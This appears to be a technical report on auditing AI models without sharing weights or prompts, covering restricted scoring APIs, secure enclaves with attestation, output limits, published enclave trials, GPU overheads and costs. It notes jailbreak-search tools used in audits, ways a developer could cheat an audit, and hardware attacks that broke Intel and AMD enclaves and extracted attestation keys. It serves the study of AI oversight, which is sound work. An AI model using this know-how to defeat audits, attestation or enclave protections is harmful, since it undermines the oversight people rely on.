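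The developer could also serve the right model but report false probabilities. An auditor can check common tokens by sampling, since a token with a reported probability of 9% should appear about 90 times in 1,000 replies. Checking a reported probability of one in a million this way would take millions of replies, and access to the probabilities was meant to make that sampling unnecessary. An auditor could check complete outputs against the signature of the model's final layer, but a restricted API withholds them to protect that layer. Stronger assurance would have to come from hardware that attests to the software it runs, or from a cryptographic proof of the calculation.

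### Which audits an API can support

A scoring API works well for audits of text that the auditor already has. An auditor could use it to check how likely a model is to give a particular set of dangerous instructions, to forecast the worst case over many queries from the probability of a chosen sentence, or to remove sampling noise from multiple-choice tests. The first two uses would need only the total log-probability of each text. According to Tlaie and Farrell, tests of whether a model reveals its training data also need only grey-box access.

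Searching for harmful responses is harder. BOA, the search program for the jailbreak oracle problem, considers up to 512 tokens at each step, so a top-20 list would omit most of the branches it might explore. Longer lists would help the search but reveal more about the final layer. Estimating the total probability of all harmful responses is harder still, because the best current method needs the weights. The method's developers have suggested a logit-based version, which an API could support if it let auditors write the start of the model's answer.

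For a reasoning model, the probability of an answer depends on reasoning that the developer may not want to show. The developer could have the model write many chains of reasoning for a prompt, score the auditor's chosen answer after each, and return only the average. If three chains in 1,000 led to the harmful answer, 10,000 chains would include about 30 that did, enough to estimate its probability to within about 18%. This would take far more computing power than scoring a single reply, and the auditor could not confirm that the developer had run all the chains.

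No API of this kind can support audits that require activations or weights, or audits meant to catch a developer that is willing to cheat. When the developer cooperates, the biggest remaining problem is keeping the test secret, because the auditor has to send the developer the exact words of every answer it wants scored.

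## How does a secure enclave let an auditor test a model without holding it?

An auditor who works through an API has to show the developer every test and trust the numbers the developer returns. A secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that even the computer's operator can't read, can help with both problems. The developer loads its weights into the enclave and the auditor loads its prompts. The test runs there, and only the agreed results come out. This stops the auditor from copying the weights and the developer from reading the prompts. However, logits that leave an enclave reveal as much about the model as the same logits from an API.

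Ordinary encryption protects a file in storage and in transit between computers, but a program normally has to decrypt the file to use it. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, explains that running a model requires direct access to its weights, inputs and outputs. An enclave hides the one place where all three exist unencrypted.

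### From a key in the chip to a signed statement

In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) describe each step of the process they used to test a Google DeepMind model. It begins in the factory, where the manufacturer (Intel or AMD, for example) burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private key from these numbers and uses it to sign messages. Anyone can check a signature with the matching public key, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that authenticate each chip's public key. The rest of the process depends on the numbers staying secret, because someone who obtained them could pass off an ordinary computer as an enclave.

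When an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key for the enclave's memory. It encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it, so the data stays secret even if an attacker controls the operating system, according to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*. The hardware also disables the debugging tools that would let an administrator watch the program run. When the enclave stops, the chip destroys the key.

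An auditor needs to know that the right program is running in the private memory, so the system measures the software as it loads. A measurement is a hash, which is a short string computed from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash. Each layer measures the next before starting it, from the firmware through the operating system to the program that runs the test. The chip then signs the full set of measurements with its key, and the signed statement is called the attestation.

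The auditor checks the attestation before sending any prompts. The signature must trace back to the manufacturer's certificate, and the measurements must match the software that the auditor agreed to. The attestation must also contain a random number that the auditor has just supplied, so that nobody can reuse an old attestation from an honest enclave. It also includes a public key that the enclave generated when it started, which the auditor uses to set up an encrypted connection that only that enclave can read. The developer makes the same checks before sending the weights. Both sides get their evidence from the chip instead of the machine's operator, as MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains.

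A measurement covers the software only as it loads. If an enclave still accepted remote logins, an administrator could log in after the attestation and change the program. The approved software therefore has to leave out support for remote login, keyboards and screens, and block any outgoing messages that the test doesn't need. One party has to launch the enclave and pay for it, but in Trask and colleagues' design that party's only special power is to switch the enclave off.

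The two sides also have to agree on the test. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe a way to do this without revealing anything secret. Each side publishes a mock version of its model or dataset, with the right format but invented contents. A researcher writes the test code against the mock versions, attaches rules for its inputs, outputs and execution, and submits everything to both sides for approval. The enclave then runs the code on the real model and data, sends the results to the agreed recipients, deletes any remaining data and shuts down.

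### How the weights get in

Pattern Labs and Anthropic designed their system for companies that want to run a confidential model on someone else's computers, but it also suits audits well. In an audit, the developer owns the model, the auditor supplies the confidential inputs, and a cloud company provides the machines.

The developer keeps the encrypted weights in ordinary cloud storage. A separate key management system holds the decryption key, so a thief who copies the stored file can't use it without also getting the key. The enclave copies in the encrypted weights and sends its attestation to the key system. If the attestation is valid, the key system encrypts the decryption key so that only this enclave can read it, then sends it to the enclave.

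The weights' security depends heavily on where the key system runs. The cloud company's own service is the most convenient option, but someone who took over the developer's cloud account could change the rules and decrypt the weights. A developer that runs the system on its own machine avoids this risk, but must build it securely and check attestations correctly, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider challenging engineering. The system can also run inside the enclave, so the key never leaves it. According to the paper, RAND's recommendations effectively require this for models that need protection from the most capable attackers. Wherever the system runs, the developer should log every use of the key and withdraw approval from retired enclave software, since an attacker could otherwise run an old version with a known flaw.

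The auditor's prompts need similar care and must stay encrypted until they are inside the enclave. In some arrangements, the cloud company decrypts a user's inputs and then forwards them to the enclave. This would defeat the purpose of an audit if the developer is also the cloud company, as Google was in the trial by Trask, Messing and colleagues.

The program inside the enclave is a generic loader that can run many different models. The weights and the details of the architecture arrive as encrypted data, so the program contains no secrets and anyone can read it to confirm that it only runs the model and doesn't copy anything. It can communicate with the outside only through one predefined channel.

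### How a GPU joins the protected environment

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate from the main processor, so an enclave on the main processor doesn't automatically protect the data it sends to the GPUs.

Some GPUs, such as Nvidia's H100, have their own protected environment. They turn off debugging tools and performance counters during the computation and produce their own attestation. In one design, only the GPU can decrypt the weights, and the main processor passes it data the processor can't read. In another, an enclave on the main processor decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the GPU, so the auditor and developer need to check both devices.

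A GPU without these features can still be attached to an enclave on the main processor. Either the hardware lets only the enclave use the GPU, or the whole virtual machine, including the GPU, serves as the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is "not airtight", because data travels to the GPU unencrypted. Treating the whole virtual machine as the enclave also gives attackers more software to target.

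The largest models need many GPUs working together, and the paper does not cover the security of the connections between them. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting hosted by FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, concludes that current enclaves are generally unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report a test using eight GPUs on a smaller but still very large model, with about 744 billion parameters. Trask, Messing and colleagues name clusters of many machines as their next step.

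### Why the auditor needs to be able to rebuild the software

Attestation confirms which software is running, but *Confidential Computing Transparency* (2024) stresses that it doesn't rule out flaws or backdoors. A measurement is only a string of characters, so the auditor has to know what software produced it.

Publishing the source code solves only part of the problem, because computers run a compiled version of it. Suppose the developer publishes harmless code but, before compiling it, adds a function that copies the prompts. The attestation would correctly report the measurement of the altered program, and an auditor who had only read the source code would have no reason to object. If the auditor compiled the code instead, it could cheat in the same way.

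Reproducible builds close this gap. They always turn the same source code into the same file, bit for bit, and therefore produce the same measurement. The auditor can read the code, compile it and compare its measurement with the one in the attestation, or ask someone it trusts to do so. Anyone who rebuilds the software honestly can detect a substitution because the measurements won't match. Where the build isn't reproducible, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest using specialised tools to compare the compiled program with its source, or using a program that an independent group has already built and checked.

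Nobody outside the chip companies can rebuild the lowest layers of software, because the source code is secret. Trask, Messing and colleagues accept this, since the parties already have to trust the manufacturer to vouch for the chip. The software is the same for every customer, so a cloud company can't tailor it to target one of them, and the auditor can reject versions that are too old. The security firm CENSUS tested protected GPUs and found that attestation mostly worked as expected, but it was less comfortable than Trask and colleagues with relying on firmware that outsiders couldn't verify.

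The trial with Google fell short of the design in other ways. The enclave's operating system is open source, but its builds use private signing keys, so outsiders can't reproduce them exactly. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation. The auditor's protection from Google therefore depended partly on Google. This arrangement seems better than a promise to keep no logs, but clearly weaker than independent verification.

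The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI says in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology lacks security certifications but still adds a significant layer of defence. ANSSI also says that providers need to make all the software that users have to trust open to attestation.

### How two parties can hide code from each other

So far, both sides have been able to read all the code. But a developer's code for running a model may contain trade secrets, and an auditor may want to hide how it grades the answers. The generic loader protects an architecture that the developer can describe as data, but not secret code.

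Trask, Messing and colleagues point out that even secret code consists of ordinary operations that aren't themselves secret, such as adding two tables of numbers. Each party can therefore submit its code with the sensitive parts blacked out. Software in the enclave checks that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data over a network or write it anywhere it could leave from. If a developer hides 200 lines, the auditor can't see how they work but can check that none of them transmits the prompts.

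The auditor's hidden code is harder to make safe. The paper says that the approved operations must also not leak the developer's secrets, but whether they do depends on how the code combines them. For example, multiplication doesn't itself send data anywhere, but hidden code could use it to compute a "score" that contains far more information about the model than the developer intended. Since the auditor receives the score, the developer also needs limits on what the hidden code can read and how much of its output can leave the enclave.

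The Google trial didn't fully test the idea. Gemini used Google's own versions of some operations, and the team decided that replacing them with open-source ones would take too much work. As a result, the auditor, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), couldn't inspect all the code or have it checked against the list. AVERI knew this and accepted it.

Hidden code also makes it harder for the auditor to know whether it tested the real model. A developer could load a safer model than the one it sells, and the enclave would run it as usual. An attestation that includes a hash of the weights can show exactly which file the auditor tested, but the public service would have to produce the same hash to show that customers get that model. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a system in which an enclave runs the audit and signs the results, which go into a public registry where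 users can check that their service runs a compliant model. According to the *AViD Workshop 2026* report, proving which model version is running is feasible with current methods.

### What the results can still reveal

Tlaie and Farrell distinguish input privacy from output privacy. An enclave provides input privacy by keeping the weights and prompts from everyone outside the computation. Output privacy limits what the recipient can work out from the results, and it needs separate protection. The design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic also calls for defences against attempts to extract the weights and architecture from a deployed model.

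Complete logits reveal the same facts about the final layer whether the model runs in an enclave or behind an API. Using an enclave could even expose more about the model if the developer trusted it enough to approve exports they would never allow through an API.

Output control limits what can leave. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 GB of data leaves a data centre, nobody can steal more than 10 GB, whatever method they use. The table applies this principle to an audit of 100 replies of 100 tokens each from Llama 3 70B, with each number stored in two bytes. At that precision, the model's weights take up about 141 GB and its final layer about 2.1 GB.

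| What leaves the enclave | Size | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| All logits | 2.6 GB | Recalculate probabilities for any sampling settings and run new analyses later |
| Log-probability of each token in the replies | 20 KB | Score the replies and see which tokens were unlikely |
| Total log-probability of each reply | 200 bytes | Compare each reply with any threshold |
| Yes-or-no verdict on each reply | 13 bytes | See which replies exceed the agreed threshold |

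The full logits take up more space than the final layer, so a size limit that allows them doesn't protect that layer. The 100 totals can't reveal more than 200 bytes of information about the weights, even if the code that produced them was malicious. But a size limit doesn't protect small secrets such as the model's width, which fits into two bytes, so the developer also has to check what the code calculates. The limit should apply to the audit as a whole, because many small results can together reveal a lot.

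Published designs mostly release summary figures. *Attestable Audits* publishes benchmark results. In the framework by Trask, Messing and colleagues, the auditor receives aggregate metrics, which might include the share of prompts that produced a harmful answer. Their trial apparently released more, since AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the model's replies.

An enclave reveals the least when it outputs only a yes-or-no verdict. Trask, Messing and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without disclosing their bank balances. Both send their balances to an enclave, which outputs only who has more, deletes everything and shuts down. A threshold audit can work the same way, with the enclave comparing the model's probability to the auditor's limit and reporting only which is higher.

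A pass-or-fail verdict may be enough for a regulator that only needs to know whether a model passed, but an auditor learns very little from it. With a limit of 0.001, a model with a probability of 0.00099 gets the same verdict as one with a probability of one in a billion. If the program that judges the replies flags a harmless one by mistake, the auditor can't find the error from the verdict alone. Releasing the flagged replies would let the auditor find it while revealing little about the model. A 100-token reply from Llama 3 70B contains at most about 212 bytes of information, and developers already sell text to customers.

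The auditor's code can also use the full logits inside the enclave without exporting them, which is a large advantage over a restricted API. BOA, the program that searches for harmful responses, could read far more tokens at each step than public APIs list, and export only the harmful replies it found, their probabilities and a count of unfinished searches. The methods that estimate the total probability of harmful answers could run there too, although they need access to the model's internals. Trask, Messing and colleagues list token-level log-likelihood audits among the tests for which evaluators request model weights. An enclave should make handing over the weights unnecessary for many of these tests.

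Output control can also cover a whole building or network. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) limits the data that can leave "weight enclaves", which are isolated networks rather than protected chips. Larger transfers must go on encrypted physical media. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests an even stricter arrangement where the most capable models answer questions in a limited number of bits and a weaker model writes the full text.

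Hurel and colleagues list enclaves, confidential inference and "no-export environments" as technical controls against model theft. Of these, only a no-export environment would stop a recipient from training an imitation on the model's logits.

### The Pour Demain design

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 paper from the Brussels think tank Pour Demain, combines an enclave with output control and a standard interface for studying a model's internals. The auditor can then measure what happens inside the model without receiving its parameters. The paper calls this "de facto glass-box" evaluation. Auditors could use it, for example, to look for suppressed abilities or dangerous knowledge that the developer has failed to remove.

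McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company Tinfoil supplied enclaves for Pour Demain's experiments, list four kinds of access the interface offers. The auditor can record activations, change the model's internal representations to see how its behaviour responds, see which specialised parts of the model handle each token, and obtain input gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the result. The system restricts and monitors outgoing data to limit how much of the model anyone could extract.

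Logits aren't on that list, though they would be easy to add because the model computes them at every step. The signals on the list need output controls at least as strict as logits would. In Llama 3 70B, the activations after all 80 layers total 655,360 numbers per token, about five times as many as the logits. The number of activations in one layer also reveals the model's width. Even if the interface never returns a parameter, whether an auditor could work some out depends on how much of this data the auditor can export.

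The paper describes three deployment arrangements that distribute trust differently so that more developers will agree to take part. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues say that either party or an outside company could host an enclave. The choice matters because the host has physical access to the machine, and the *AViD Workshop 2026* report warns that enclaves typically offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks.

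Pour Demain considers the enclave technology ready for production, but the interface still has to be built and tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also notes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in use. A newer technical brief from Pour Demain makes some progress toward closing it. According to McCann-Sayles and Verma, the brief shows an existing tool for reading activations working inside an enclave, with access controls. They report no measurements of how much an auditor could learn about the weights from the data it was allowed to export.

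## What have enclave audits shown in practice, and what do they cost?

Four published trials have tested language models inside enclaves. Only the latest, in August 2026, used a developer's secret weights, and its auditors received the model's replies as text. As far as the published accounts show, no trial has given an outside auditor the logits or log-probabilities of a proprietary model.

| Trial | Model | Hardware | Test data | What left the enclave |
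|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic, 2024 | GPT-2 | H100 GPU on Microsoft's cloud | Five rows of a public biology dataset | Results, to the researcher who ran the test |
| *Attestable Audits*, 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B, quantized | Main processor only, on Amazon's cloud | 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks | One overall score per benchmark |
| Pour Demain and Tinfoil, June 2026 | GLM-5.1 | Eight H200 GPUs | Not reported | Data from tools that read activations; amount not reported |
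| Google DeepMind, AVERI, MLCommons, Singapore AI Safety Institute and OpenMined, August 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | One H100 GPU on Google's cloud | Unused safety prompts and a private Singaporean set | The model's replies, which only the auditor could decrypt |

### Practice runs with public models

In the 2024 trial, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute used public stand-ins to rehearse an audit in which both the model and the test questions would be confidential. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, and the Institute used part of CAMEL-bio, a public dataset. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues timed the process with everyone on one call. Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, including only 1 minute and 11 seconds to move the files into the enclave, run the model and return the results.

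Participants found that the process showed them too much technical detail, and wanted something as simple as a web browser's padlock icon. The researcher running the test could also see the model's whole architecture, which was harmless with GPT-2, but a developer would be unlikely to accept this for a model whose design is secret.

For *Attestable Audits*, researchers at the University of Cambridge used a type of Amazon enclave that can't include a GPU. They had to shrink Llama 3.1 8B to four bits per weight to fit it into memory, and the shrunken model generated 1.84 tokens per second. At that speed, a 100-token answer takes 54 seconds, compared with half a second for the full-precision model on an ordinary GPU.

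The paper reports that running the model in the enclave costs 2.2 times as much as on an ordinary processor and 21.7 times as much as on a GPU. Its prices support only the first figure. For 100,000 tokens, the enclave cost $5.80, an ordinary machine with the same number of working cores cost $2.61, and the GPU cost $0.12. The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU, and 21.7 is the ordinary machine's cost relative to the GPU's.

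Little of this cost came from keeping the model secret. With equal numbers of cores, the enclave was only about 10% slower than the ordinary machine. It cost over twice as much mainly because the researchers had to rent eight cores to give the enclave four. Most of the remaining cost came from running without a GPU. The researchers expected a GPU version to cost as little as five times the normal price, and later measurements on GPUs have been far better.

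Shrinking the model is a more serious problem for an audit. The enclave version scored 51.4% on MMLU, the general knowledge test, and the full-precision version scored 58.9%. Some of the gap may come from noise or other settings, since three runs of the shrunken model ranged from 48.6% to 52.6%. The design lets an enclave certify that a small model came from a particular large one, but this doesn't show that the two behave alike. Any difference in behavior would especially matter to an auditor looking for one-in-a-million outputs, because a change too small to affect a benchmark score could still make such an output several times more likely.

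### Reading activations in a very large model

Pour Demain's trial showed that an enclave can hold a model about 90 times larger. The model, GLM-5.1 from the Chinese company Z.ai, has roughly 744 billion parameters. It was recent but not among the most capable models. Louie's *TAI #210* reports that it scored 40 on a composite index of ability, when the leading model scored 60. GLM-5.1 belongs to an open-weight series, so the trial didn't put a developer's secrets at risk.

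The trial ran vllm-lens, a tool from the UK's AI institute that copies a model's activations while the model runs. Confidential mode, the GPU's protected setting, added 6.7% to GLM-5.1's running time in normal use and 33.4% with the tool attached, according to McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company supplied the enclaves. They also give more detailed timings, apparently from another model that they don't name.

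| How the model ran | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal serving | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| One instruction at a time, no tool | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| One instruction at a time, with the tool | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

A GPU needs hundreds of instructions from the main processor to write one token. Serving software normally records the whole sequence once, then replays it with a single instruction per token. The tool's code has to run between the model's layers, and a replay would skip it, so the tool turns recording off and the processor sends every instruction separately. Confidential mode makes sending each instruction slower because it encrypts the link between the processor and the GPU, but it hardly affects the GPU's own arithmetic. The middle row of the table confirms this, since sending instructions one at a time causes nearly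 all the extra overhead even without the tool.

The percentages leave out the larger slowdown from switching off the recording, which made the model about 3.5 times slower in ordinary mode too. With both the tool and confidential mode on, a run took 4.9 times as long as normal serving with neither. An auditor who wants activations would therefore gain more from a better tool than from a faster enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest recording every layer except those under study, though nobody had built this when they wrote.

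They don't mention measuring log-probabilities. An auditor who needs only those could probably avoid the slow mode, because normal serving software already uses the logits to pick each token.

### The Gemini trial

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 27, 2026) announced that outside auditors had tested a proprietary Google model without seeing its weights or showing Google their prompts. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was the fastest and cheapest in its family and had been on general release for over a year.

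AVERI ran one evaluation with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark maintained by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed, and covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the other, using its own prompts to look for content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Google couldn't see the replies either, so it would learn how its model had failed only if the auditors told it.

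AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), which summarises AVERI's own account. The partners published no safety score. The public learned that the method works, but nothing about how safe Gemini is.

Trask, Messing and colleagues acknowledge the three weaknesses described earlier: unchecked Google code, operating-system builds that outsiders can't reproduce, and attestation by Google's own services. All three weaken the auditor's protection, not Google's.

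The people reporting these results also took part in the trial, and half of the report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation. They took their figure for computing overhead, under 5%, from a 2023 Nvidia article about the H100 rather than timing the trial. The account of the 2024 pilot also quotes a figure below 5%, which was not measured in the pilot.

The auditors graded text, so the trial didn't test whether Google would let exact probabilities leave the enclave. Trask, Messing and colleagues write that usually only evaluators with close ties to a developer, such as its own employees, get the weights for such work. To use the same enclave to compute likelihoods for outsiders, Google would have to approve different code and decide how many numbers the auditor could take out.

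### How much slower do GPUs run?

In benchmarks, confidential mode reduced a GPU's speed by anywhere from under 1% to more than half. The benchmarks cover two generations of Nvidia hardware, Hopper (including the H100 and H200) and the newer Blackwell (including the B200 and B300).

*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) gave an early estimate of under 7% performance loss for most typical queries, and almost none for larger models and longer texts. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, measured much larger losses on a single H100 because they kept swapping models in and out of its memory, which sent all the weights across the encrypted link each time. An audit of one model loads it once, so the lower figure is the better guide, though an auditor comparing many versions of a model would face the loading delay repeatedly.

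The most capable models need several GPUs, and the best public evidence on multi-GPU systems comes from companies that sell confidential computing. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) reports tests on eight-GPU H200 and B300 systems. Verma and Drean work for Tinfoil, which also took part in Pour Demain's trial. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) covers tests of eight B200s for Confidential.ai. Phala, another vendor, hosts a further study on its website.

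| Source | Hardware | Work | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* | Hopper | Typical queries | Under 7% for most |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | One H100 | Swapping between models | 31–41% |
| Verma and Drean | Hopper | Full load | About 14% |
| Verma and Drean | Blackwell | Full load | About 25–30% |
| Phala | B300 | Writing text with models that use all their weights for each token | 13–22% |
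| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | A 229-billion-parameter model, adapted software | About 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | The same model and software | About 3% |

The two teams mostly agree despite the gap between 3% and 30% on Blackwell, because they mainly tested different software. Asad and Grunseid used serving software modified for confidential mode. When they ran standard software on a single GPU, with the processor sending instructions one at a time, they lost 35% to 39%. Verma and Drean mainly used standard software, but saw the delay between tokens rise by as little as 1% with a version that Nvidia had adapted. Nvidia describes the overheads on Blackwell as "minimal", which is fair for well-adapted software but misleading for much of what people run.

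Asad and Grunseid demonstrated the main cause with a test program that imitates a model writing one token, which takes 181 instructions. Confidential mode increased the time per token from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds when the processor sent the instructions separately, but only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds when the program replayed a recording of them. The same effect slowed the activation tool in Pour Demain's trial.

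The slowdown from confidential mode also depends on how busy the machine is, because many requests can share the fixed overhead of each step. Verma and Drean ran Kimi K2.6, another very large model, on eight B300s with standard software. Confidential mode increased the delay between tokens by 118% with one short request at a time and by 49% with 32 long requests at once. Auditors can benefit from batching because they can submit thousands of prompts together and don't need immediate replies.

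Splitting a model across more GPUs increases the slowdown because the GPUs have to exchange more messages for every token. With a single request, Kimi K2.6 ran at 59% of its normal speed on four GPUs and 46% on eight.

The newer hardware loses more speed partly because it protects more. Hopper GPUs, such as the eight H200s in Pour Demain's trial, exchange data unencrypted even in confidential mode and rely on the switch that connects them to keep it private. Blackwell encrypts this traffic, so its privacy doesn't depend on the switch, but the switch can no longer speed up the work by adding numbers as they pass through. A slow link also reduces a faster chip's speed by a larger proportion. In the study on Phala's website, the same software lost about 10% of its speed on a slower Blackwell card and 26% on the B300.

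None of these figures is very exact. Verma and Drean generally ran each configuration once. Asad and Grunseid at first measured a loss of 16% on a task where the true figure was 2%, because an earlier test had left the GPU in a bad state and they hadn't restarted it. They also assumed the enclave was secure and didn't time its startup or attestation. *OpenPcc* (2026) covers some of what they left out, using an H100 prototype that adds attestation, a secure connection and tamper-proof logs. These additions lengthened each request by less than 10% of the time the GPU spent on it.

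### What would a probability audit cost?

None of these benchmarks measured log-probability output, but they suggest that sending logits out of the GPU would add little time. A full set of logits from a model like Llama 3 70B takes up about 256 KB per token. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, a transfer of that size in confidential mode ran at 4.9 GB per second, so it would take about 50 microseconds. That is 2% of the time per token in their small test program, and it would be a much smaller share for a large model. If the GPU picks out the log-probability of the auditor's chosen token, only a few bytes need to leave the GPU.

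Scoring may have a higher overhead than that suggests on a large model. It only involves processing input text, which on a single GPU is mostly arithmetic that confidential mode barely affects. But when Asad and Grunseid split a model across several GPUs, encrypted traffic between the chips slowed input processing more than any other step, and they name work with long inputs and short outputs as one cause of losses of 30% to 40%. A scoring audit is an extreme case of such work, so anyone budgeting for one on a multi-GPU system should probably assume an overhead nearer 40% than 3% until somebody measures it.

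Even a 40% overhead would add little to the cost of scoring answers. At the GPU price of $0.12 per 100,000 tokens from *Attestable Audits*, scoring the 75,000 harmful answers in the audit described earlier, with 100 tokens in each, would cost about $9 for an 8-billion-parameter model, or about $13 with the overhead, ignoring the prompts. A frontier model would cost far more per token, but the total would still be modest. If the enclave released only text, the auditor would have to sample replies instead. Sampling 22.5 billion replies to look for one-in-a-million outputs would cost $2.7 million at the same price, and the overhead would add another $1.1 million.

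In the study on Phala's website, loading GPT-OSS-120B, a model with about 120 billion parameters, took 287 seconds with the default software. This delay is inconvenient for a service that has to restart often, but negligible for an audit lasting several days.

An auditor who also wants to fine-tune the model would need to budget for that separately. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode slowed training by 10% to 13% on eight B200s. Verma and Drean measured slowdowns of 18% to 21% when they trained all of a model's weights, and about 30% with a popular method that trains only a small set of added weights. That method does less arithmetic but needs much of the same communication, so the overhead takes up a larger share of the time.

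### Agreements and code review

Trask, Messing and colleagues say the main obstacle to these audits is now "the procedural overhead and human coordination required for legal agreements and code review" rather than computing overhead. They give no hours or costs for this work. In the only published timing, from 2024, people spent almost 27 minutes of a 28-minute session agreeing on a test that used five rows of public data. The session involved no real secrets for lawyers to negotiate over, and the timing doesn't seem to include the work both organisations did to set up servers and change firewall rules.

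The Gemini trial took much more work. According to OpenMined, Google's security, legal and engineering staff all took part. OpenMined had spent nearly a decade developing the software, with contributions from over 400 people, and philanthropic grants paid for much of that development. Even so, a labour shortage limited what AVERI could check. A developer willing to spend more on rebuilding its model from open-source components could have given the auditor a stronger guarantee.

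Someone also has to pay the auditors. AVERI took no money for its work on the trial. Its policy is to refuse cash from frontier AI companies, though several, including Google DeepMind, give it free use of their models. MINT Research reports that Miles Brundage, who leads AVERI, has raised two ways to fund audits on a larger scale. Companies could pay into a common fund, or the audited company could pay but have no say in who audits it.

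Later audits should take less work if the parties can reuse their contracts and approved code. Trask, Messing and colleagues hope that standard procedures will eventually remove almost all the human work. How much remains depends on the type of audit. In an open-ended investigation, each answer leads to a new question, and both sides must approve any new code. If every approval took as long as in 2024, 20 rounds would take nine hours of everyone's time. A threshold audit avoids most of this because the same short program can score any text. Once both sides approve the program and the form of its output, the auditor can submit new secret prompts without another review.

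## How have secure enclaves been broken?

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that defeated Intel or AMD enclaves using equipment that cost less than $1,000. All three required physical access to the machine. In 2026, other researchers broke enclaves using only software. None of these attacks targeted an audit, but several could work against one. The danger depends largely on who controls the machine.

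### What both sides have to trust

The developer and the auditor trust the chip maker, its signing keys and its closed-source firmware. They also trust the attested software, which may contain bugs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could take over an enclave by sending it data it handles badly, or watch everything it does if someone has started it in debug mode. Someone could also tamper with the hardware before it reaches the data centre.

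Finally, both sides trust that nobody will physically tamper with the machine. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud company would need the chip maker's help to break an enclave, and that it couldn't recover the data even by inspecting the memory. The 2025 attacks contradict this, including for Intel TDX, which protected the main processor in the Gemini trial.

### Attacks on the memory

The attacks exploit a weakness in how server processors encrypt memory. If a program writes the same data to the same place twice, the encrypted version is the same both times. An observer can therefore recognise repeated values, and can sometimes work out what they are by matching them to earlier ones whose contents are known.

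Intel's older enclaves for personal computers didn't have this weakness, because the encryption changed with every write. But according to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), they were limited to 512 MB of memory, and Intel gave up that protection to support up to 1 TB on servers. Large language models need the extra memory.

All three attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. In the table, SGX is Intel's technology for protecting a single program, while TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines. DDR5 is a newer type of memory than DDR4.

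| Attack | Enclaves broken | Memory | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | SGX, SEV-SNP | DDR4 | Under €50 | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap | SGX | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | An attestation key |
| TEE.fail | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key, and signing keys from a program in an AMD enclave |

A team at KU Leuven and British universities developed Battering RAM, which got past the fixes Intel and AMD had issued for the team's earlier attack, BadRAM. KU Leuven says Battering RAM leaves no trace, so an auditor couldn't discover it afterwards. WireTap only observes memory traffic, but SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that this was enough to extract the key SGX uses for attestation.

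TEE.fail extended this approach to current servers. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000, which made the attack seem impractical for most people, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts. The attack also requires control of the machine's operating system, which its operator already has. The researchers extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine and used it to sign false reports for unprotected programs.

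The researchers got past Nvidia's checks by presenting an attestation from a GPU in a different computer as if it came from their own. They didn't need to break the GPU's protection to do this. On AMD, they exposed only the keys of a program inside the enclave, not the key that AMD's chips use for attestation.

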